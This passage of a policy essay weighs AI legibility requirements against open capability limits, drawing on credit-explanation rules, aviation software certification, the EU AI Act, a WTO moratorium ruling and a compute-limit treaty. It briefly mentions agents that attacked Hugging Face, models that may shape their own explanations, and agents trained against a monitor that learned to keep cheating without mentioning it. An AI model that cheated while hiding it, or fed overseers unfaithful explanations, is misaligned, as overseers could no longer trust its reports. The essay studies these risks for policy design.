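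Lenders didn't have to choose a readable model, because the law accepts reasons they work out after the model has made its prediction. One common tool, SHAP, estimates how much each input raised or lowered an applicant's predicted risk by comparing the model's predictions with and without that input. The lender can then report the inputs that raised the risk most.

The researchers had several such tools name four inputs for each of 3,000 rejected applicants. They checked whether the model also rejected other people who resembled the applicant on those inputs, and whether improving the inputs lowered the predicted risk more than changing inputs at random did. The best tools passed both tests, even on complex models. Some did no better than picking inputs at random, so a lender using one of them could send out letters that looked like explanations but had little to do with the decision.

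Even the good tools left a lot out. When the researchers looked for changes that might get an applicant accepted within a year, changing a few inputs often wasn't enough with the complex models, so a person could follow the advice and be refused again.

The duty affected what lenders built. Blattner and colleagues report that many hesitated to adopt machine learning, or adopted it in forms that gave up much of its value, because they weren't sure they could comply. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (FinRegLab, 2023) reports that others limited the complexity of their models, explained them after the fact, or did both. Even so, by 2023 machine-learning models were deciding hundreds of thousands of applications every week. The law seems to have delayed the use of machine learning and made it less useful, mostly for cautious lenders, but neither study measures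 the size of these effects.

Accepting explanations after the fact may even have served regulators better than insisting on readable models. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) consider a regulator whose aims differ from a lender's and who can understand only a simple summary of a complex model. The regulator can allow only models simple enough to read in full, or allow complex models and reject those whose summaries look bad. In their theory, the first policy is better only if the two sides' aims differ greatly, if the summary doesn't reveal that difference, or if simple models work nearly as well as complex ones.

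They then tested both policies on credit data. An unrestricted lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a very simple model reduced the gap to 3.5 points and made predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model that nobody could read, but constraining its general summary, reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and using a summary aimed at racial disparities almost eliminated it.

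### Aviation software

Aviation has much stricter rules. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. If a requirement says that an alarm must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, an engineer can point to the lines that compare the altitude and check the gear. Code that serves no requirement is suspicious, because it might do something nobody intended. The manufacturer has to satisfy the aviation authority that this has been done before the software flies. How much evidence it needs depends on the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no consequences.

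*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why neural networks fit this system badly. A network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The usual way of checking that tests are thorough also stops working. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, and a branch that no test reaches may reveal a missing test or an unintended function. But every part of a neural network contributes to every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

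As early as 2021, a joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE reviewed the existing methods and concluded that they weren't enough on their own (SAE International, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, 2021).

These rules have excluded some uses of machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially accepts machine learning only in components below levels A and B, and only if developers train it in advance on labelled examples. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft industry standard, describes similar limits. The standard goes no higher than level C and excludes systems that keep learning in use. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA doesn't relax the requirements for a network merely because it is one part of a larger system.

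Developers adapted by starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Collins Aerospace chose one that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and replaced its computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network. The function was only level D because the pilot could ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on how such evidence could show compliance.

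European regulators are making a similar change more generally. EASA's "learning assurance" requires evidence about the data, the training and the network's performance in new conditions. EASA still wants explanations that suit engineers and pilots, but where nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic, it expects additional safety measures instead. Aviation regulators are therefore starting to allow neural networks by accepting different evidence, although nobody has learned to trace a weight to a requirement.

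The joint committee's standard has taken a long time. Work began in 2019, and the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given a target of December 31, 2026. EASA (2026) still presented its AI specifications as a proposal in a paper for a September conference. In the meantime, both authorities consider individual projects. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European projects to involve runway-overrun warnings and then traffic detection.

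The tracing rule has thus delayed the use of neural networks in less critical functions by several years, and it still excludes them from functions at levels A and B, with no end date. It is harder to judge how much capability aviation has lost. Conventional software already flew aircraft safely, so regulators could keep neural networks out of the most critical functions without grounding any aircraft. The loss is probably greatest in tasks that conventional software does badly, such as interpreting camera images in poor visibility.

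### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general transparency rule. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions with information such as the system's accuracy and known limitations. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, so a model that screens job applicants or scores borrowers can count as high-risk while the same technology in a translation app does not.

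Article 13 doesn't say how interpretable the output must be. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* distinguishes models simple enough to trace from input to output from complex models that need a separate method to explain them afterwards. Article 13 doesn't limit providers to the first kind, so a neural network with good documentation and a reliable explanation tool could probably comply.

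Nobody can yet say what the duty has done to AI systems, because it hasn't started to apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

The Act may be stricter in aviation than its wording suggests. EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 13, and Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. The same general duty could therefore mean a few pages of instructions for a hiring tool but years of certification for a flight system.

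### How far the record carries over to frontier models

Domingos's prediction failed, but that is only weak evidence that a legibility requirement wouldn't restrict capable systems. Data protection and credit law accept an explanation worked out afterwards, which is much less than requiring reasoning that people can follow. Only the aviation standard required engineers to account for how the software worked inside, and it did keep neural networks out of the systems it covered. One case can't establish a pattern, but the aviation standard resembles a strict legibility requirement more than the other rules do.

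Explanations after the fact are also harder to produce for a general-purpose agent than for a credit model. A credit model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number, so a lender can change each of the 652 inputs in turn and quickly rerun the model. An agent that has worked on a project for two days may have read thousands of files and messages. Changing one of them and rerunning the job could take another two days, and the agent might act differently the second time by chance.

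Debevoise warns that a language model's account of why it did something almost certainly won't be accurate, although asking the agent would be easier. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, consider explanations after the fact "fool's gold" even for narrower systems. They would rather use interpretable models where appropriate and openly accept any loss of accuracy. If they are right, a frontier rule modelled on credit law would exclude very little, and overseers would learn little from it.

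In the lending studies, the regulator also knew what to look for. Racial disparity in approvals can be measured, so a summary can target it. With an AI agent, as Hubinger's critic warned, overseers may not know what to look for, and the agent may influence the explanation. In Blattner and colleagues' theory, which was designed for lenders and regulators, fully readable models are better when the two sides' aims differ greatly or a summary can't detect the difference. Extending the theory to an AI system with its own aims is a stretch, but the theory does make their lending results a poor argument against requiring readable reasoning from such systems.

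The behaviour of officials may be a better guide to AI legibility rules. The Court of Justice settled on a kind of explanation that existing systems could provide, EU lawmakers postponed Article 13 before it could exclude anything, and aviation authorities looked for other evidence when tracing proved impossible. Anyone who supports a legibility requirement as a cap on capability should expect similar pressure to soften it once it threatens a valuable system. Aviation authorities have not relaxed their requirements at levels A and B, but they had working conventional software to fall back on. A government that barred the most capable general-purpose models would often have no equally capable substitute.

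These rules also covered only some uses of AI, so they hardly affected the best systems. While aviation authorities kept neural networks out of flight-critical software, researchers went on improving them for translation, image recognition and conversation. But a legibility requirement for general-purpose models would apply to the systems where most of that progress now happens.

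## Whether it would be better to limit capability openly

Anyone who supports a legibility requirement mainly because it would hold back the strongest systems could ask for that limit directly. That might be safer, because officials have often softened explanation rules when a valuable system was at stake. Critics could also call the indirect approach a disguised pause.

### What "disguised" can mean

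Lawmakers who want to stop the strongest systems might present the rule as a matter of fairness to loan applicants. Speeches, memos and earlier drafts would be the evidence of this hidden aim.

A rule could also have the unstated effect of holding back the strongest systems, whether or not anyone wanted that. The evidence for such an effect is how much the rule reduces capability.

The rule could also set a test that developers are formally allowed to take but that no system above some level of capability can pass. The record of who has applied and who has passed would show this.

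A rule can have one of these faults without the others. Lawmakers might secretly hope for a cap but pass a rule that only raises computing bills by 5%. Another rule might block every frontier release for years even though everyone sincerely regards it as a safety measure.

The proposals so far show little sign of a hidden aim to limit capability. The 2023 proposal for an explainability law was presented from the outset as a search for an alternative to a pause, and Hubinger volunteered that his gate is in some sense based on capability. The charge of concealment would fit better if a legislature adopted one of these proposals without giving the reasons for it.

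A legibility rule's unstated effect on capability is harder to dismiss, but lawmakers would have some excuse for not stating it. The size of the effect depends on future research into monitoring, so nobody could put an accurate figure in the bill, though lawmakers could still admit that they don't know how large it is.

Whether the test is impossible depends on its wording. If people had to be able to read everything a company's agents wrote, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would already fail because they wrote too much. A rule that a monitor must catch 95 of 100 sabotage attempts is demanding, but some capable systems might meet it.

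### How a trade panel judged a similar charge

The World Trade Organization once had to decide whether a government was running a moratorium that it denied. The European Communities, which handled trade for what is now the EU, had approved more than ten genetically modified products under a law that required approval for each one, but the approvals stopped in October 1998. The environmental news service edie reported that Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had signed a declaration that they would allow no new approvals until Europe had rules on labelling and tracing modified crops. Nobody formally adopted or published a moratorium, though. Companies could still apply, and applications could still advance "in fits and starts", as the US trade representative's office put it, but none received final approval.

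The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003. The United States relied on the absence of approvals and on statements by European officials confirming the moratorium. According to WTO (2006), the EC "categorically denied" that any moratorium had existed. Yet Reuters had reported in July 2000 that the European Commission considered the moratorium illegal.

The WTO panel's report, *European Communities* (2006), concluded that Europe had applied a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the moratorium was "general" because it covered every pending application and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel also examined 27 products individually and found undue delay in 24.

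The panel found that Europe broke the rules by unduly delaying its own approval procedures. It did not object to strict approval rules as such. The complainants hadn't challenged the approval law, and Europe kept its right to assess a crop's risks before approving it, as CORDIS, the EU's research news service, pointed out.

Suppose a regulator receives 27 applications under a legibility rule and refuses 24 of them on time because the systems failed a published test. It has applied a strict rule. If those 24 applications were instead still waiting after four years and the regulator couldn't justify the wait, a judge could reasonably call that a moratorium, though the systems stay off the market in both cases. The panel's approach therefore works against officials who won't decide, but it does little about a test that is too hard to pass. It is also only an analogy for AI law, because the duty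 to avoid undue delay came from a trade agreement.

Because the panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay approvals and not as a health measure in its own right, Europe also didn't have to show that a risk assessment supported it. The law professor Sungjoon Cho suggests in ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* that this classification spared the panel a burdensome task. *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a blog post on the ruling, objects that a moratorium is a ban whether or not anyone has enacted it. If Europe had openly passed a ban, its opponents wouldn't have had to prove that it existed and could have started with whether it was justified.

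The ruling also came late. Europe had approved a modified sweet corn in May 2004, an approval that Scott described in *The Scientist* as the end of the moratorium. In 2006, the panel could only recommend that Europe correct the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. Europe counted 34 approvals by December 2010, according to WTO (2010), but the United States was still complaining about delays. An AI developer who won a similar case after three years would probably be defending an obsolete model.

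### Two proposals for an open limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would limit how much computation can be used to train AI. They work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and want to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

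The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another model on that scale would be illegal.

Governments would enforce the limit by finding the world's AI chips and monitoring how people use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore do modest work unsupervised but could hardly train a forbidden model in secret.

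A fixed limit on computation gets looser as better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run within the limit could, after three years, produce a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computation. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

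The United States and China would lead the coalition and could change the thresholds. Conditions for lifting the restrictions could include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would start with one country, the United States. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*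 that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

Some current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. There was no news of a hearing or vote by early December.

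The bill states its aim openly, but its definition may cover more than voters expect. The summary counts a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Leading models already match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much office work. Read literally, a permanent ban on superintelligence might cover products people use today. The final wording could be narrower, but an open limit can also have an unstated effect if its name suggests something much rarer than its definition covers.

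### Which systems each rule would stop

Supporters of a legibility requirement say that its limit falls roughly where danger begins. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they chose a low limit of 10²⁴ operations without claiming that danger begins there.

Both rules would stop some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example of a harmless one. People can't follow how it reaches a prediction, but it can't send messages, write software or pursue a plan. ESM3 is a much larger protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, which used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train it. Before any exemptions, the two rules would treat these systems roughly as follows:

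| System | Legibility rule for all AI | Training limit of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Allowed, because people could read their reasoning | Almost certainly too large to train |
| AlphaFold 2 | Barred | Allowed without approval |
| ESM3 | Barred | Barred by a small margin |
| A future small agent with opaque reasoning and much better algorithms | Barred | Allowed |

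Exemptions would deal with most harmless cases. Lawmakers could apply the legibility rule only to general-purpose systems that act in the world, and the treaty's exceptions for specialised AI might cover ESM3. But some protein models could help a person design something dangerous, so an exemption would still need conditions. Requiring legibility would be a poor condition, because the danger comes from what the user does with a correct answer.

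A legibility rule would not stop an agent that explains in plain English how it will break into a computer and then does so, unless someone reads the explanation in time to intervene. A training limit would work better here, but only if it took effect before the agent existed. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so Astra and its predecessors could stay in service even if governments adopted it tomorrow. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments would have to control its use as well as further training.

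### Counting and judging

Computation is much easier to check than legibility. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Two inspectors with the same accurate records should calculate roughly the same number of operations.

Two people judging legibility could easily disagree. Suppose a rule requires readers to be able to follow 80% of a model's reasoning, and two experts each read the same 200 passages. If one can follow 180 (90%) and the other 150 (75%), the model passes with the first expert and fails with the second. An architecture rule would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to decide which parts of a design count as readable.

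The difference matters most between countries that don't trust each other. An American inspector could count chips in a Chinese data centre without seeing the models' reasoning. To check legibility, the inspector would need access to the models and their reasoning, which might include commercial or military secrets. Chip monitoring could also leak sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues concede, but inspections of reasoning would probably leak more.

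The treaty would still require some judgement. Inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, and whether a medium-sized training run used a forbidden method. Officials would have to decide which research counted as dangerous. Only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research, so interviews and whistleblower protections might uncover much of the secret work. But neither method produces a number that anyone can check.

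An open limit on capability can still be hard to measure. Lifting the limit would require the most judgement, because someone would have to decide whether alignment methods work, and counting can't settle that. A legibility rule requires officials to judge each model before its release, while the treaty postpones the hardest judgement until people want to end the halt. The Sanders bill needs judgement at the start, because someone has to decide which systems match human ability across a broad range of tasks.

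### What developers would do in response

A legibility rule rewards research into understanding AI reasoning, as its supporters hope, but it also rewards text that only looks like an explanation, which may be easier to produce. If a regulator checks only whether the reasoning is clear, a developer could train a second model to write a tidy account of whatever the first one did. Readers might be able to follow that account even if it had nothing to do with the first model's actual computation.

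Testers could catch some of this by changing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If a model's notes say that a bridge must carry 40 tonnes and the tester changes the figure to 80, a design that depends on the notes should get stronger. If the design stays the same, the model may not be using the notes. But it might also have noticed the mistake and ignored it, so one such test proves little. Rewarding models for a monitor's approval is also risky. When OpenAI did this with agents, too much of the training taught them to keep cheating without mentioning it.

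A computing limit encourages a different kind of avoidance. Developers who can't use more computation have a strong reason to research ways to get more from what they have, and that research weakens the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7. At the usual rate of threefold a year, that amounts to nearly two years of progress. The limit therefore depends on the treaty's research ban, even though the drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

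An open limit also gives an individual developer no reward for good behaviour. Under the treaty, a company that fully understood its model still couldn't train one above 10²⁴ operations until governments lifted the halt for everyone. A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 has the same weakness. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law that expressly ended the moratorium. A developer couldn't meet that condition through safety research and could only lobby Congress.

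### What voters and courts could judge

If a legislature bans training runs above a certain size, voters can ask how much capability they will lose and whether the danger justifies it. They can also vote against the people responsible. A court can consider whether the legislature had the power to pass the ban. If the same loss comes from thousands of decisions about whether a model's reasoning is clear enough, it is much harder to see, and nobody is obviously to blame for it.

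A legibility requirement may attract people who would never agree on a ban. Those who think capable AI is safe can support the requirement because they expect good systems to pass, while those who think it is dangerous can support it because they expect them to fail. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, because people accept the rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Democracies pass many laws this way, and doing so is not dishonest if everyone can see what the test is.

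Such an agreement may not survive the first important result. If the best model fails, people who expected it to pass will say that the test is wrong. With an open ban, people have this argument before the ban becomes law, which makes it harder to pass but perhaps harder to undermine afterwards. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described even a failed attempt as a sign that Sanders believes the public wants much more aggressive AI policy. If he is right, supporters of a limit have less reason to pursue it indirectly.

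### Choosing one or using both

People who think that the next few generations of AI could kill everyone have good reason to prefer an open limit on capability. A legibility rule would allow a dangerous system as long as its reasoning stayed readable, and there might be pressure to weaken the test just when it mattered most. Countries that distrust each other could verify a limit on chips. One country's legibility rule wouldn't stop developers in other countries, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the US paused completely, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

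For people who are less sure of the danger, the treaty is far too restrictive. It would forbid new general-purpose models on the scale of those from early 2025, possibly for decades, no matter how well anyone understood them. A legibility rule would leave open the possibility that a much stronger model is safe to use, and its developer would know what they had to show. A single government could also adopt such a rule without first finding every AI chip in the world.

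A government could use both rules, because a training limit controls what developers build next, while a legibility rule controls which systems people may use and preserves evidence when something goes wrong. The legibility rule would matter even during a halt, because companies would still be running the models they already had. The people deciding whether to end the halt would also need to know whether alignment methods were working, and readable reasoning is one of the few ways to check.

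Under the Sanders bill, the pause would last until the new agency had rules and a review process, and a legibility test could be one of those rules. Voters would then know that there was a limit, and developers would know one of the conditions for getting past it. But this arrangement could still hide a ban if the agency chose a test that no advanced system could pass. The temporary pause would then become permanent without another vote.

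Using both rules would also impose the burdens of both, but those burdens overlap. While a training limit was in force, new models would be small enough that they would probably still need to write out much of their reasoning, so keeping it readable might add little burden. Most of the burden would fall on existing frontier models. Someone who opposes any limit on capability gains nothing from the combination and would do better to argue for a weak legibility rule alone.

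### Making a legibility rule candid

A drafter who chose a legibility rule could answer much of the charge that it is a disguised cap on capability by acknowledging the limit in the law's statement of purpose. The drafter could write, for example, that the law bars general-purpose systems whose reasoning people can't follow, even if those systems outperform every lawful alternative. Legislators would then be told about the limit before they voted. If the sponsors also want to slow AI down for its own sake, they should say so in the same clause.

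The law would also need a published test. Developers should know before they start an expensive training run what kinds of task the regulator will use, how good the monitor will be and what score they need. The regulator would have to keep the individual tasks secret, or developers would train for them. The European moratorium suggests that a regulator should also have to decide each application by a deadline and give written reasons for a refusal. It should publish how many systems developers have submitted and how many have passed, failed or are still waiting, so that outsiders could spot a moratorium within a year or two without a three-year court case.

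Finally, developers need a real way to qualify. Lawmakers can check this before they vote by having independent testers run the proposed test on existing models. If a 2025 model passes and Astra fails, they will know roughly where the limit falls. If every capable model fails, the law would be a ban, at least for now. The law could also accept other evidence, such as a reliable reading of the model's internal numbers, so developers can still qualify if chains of thought stop being useful.

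Even a test that some systems can pass today may become impossible to pass later. A drafter could plan for this by requiring a new vote if no frontier model passed for, for example, two years. The legislature would then have to either relax the test or openly keep it as a ban. Legislatures often miss deadlines, so the drafter would also have to specify what happens if the legislature doesn't vote. If the rule lapses, developers have a reason to wait or to fail on purpose. If it stays in force, the country has a ban that its legislature never voted for, which the clause was meant to prevent.
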